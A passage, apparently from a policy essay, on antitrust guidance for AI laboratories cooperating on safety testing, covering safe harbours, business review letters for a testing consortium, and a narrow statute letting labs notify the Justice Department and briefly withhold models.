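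Useful guidance does not yet exist. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. They were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants the new guidelines to include safe harbours, meaning conditions under which the agencies will not sue, for work on AI safety and security. Restoring the old safe harbours would not help much, because a consortium of all the leading laboratories would not qualify. The old safe harbours mostly covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, or research projects that left at least three independent rivals outside.

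The case for guidance is stronger for test methods and reports. A consortium could describe its membership, voting and appeals in one request for a business review letter, so that it would not need a new letter for every quarterly revision. It could leave thresholds and required responses to governments, an arrangement the subscribers' complaint accepts. Waiting for governments would be too slow if several laboratories discovered the same dangerous ability a week before release. A narrow statute like the Schiff–Banks bill would be most useful in that case, because the laboratories could notify the Justice Department and briefly hold back their models while officials decided what to do.
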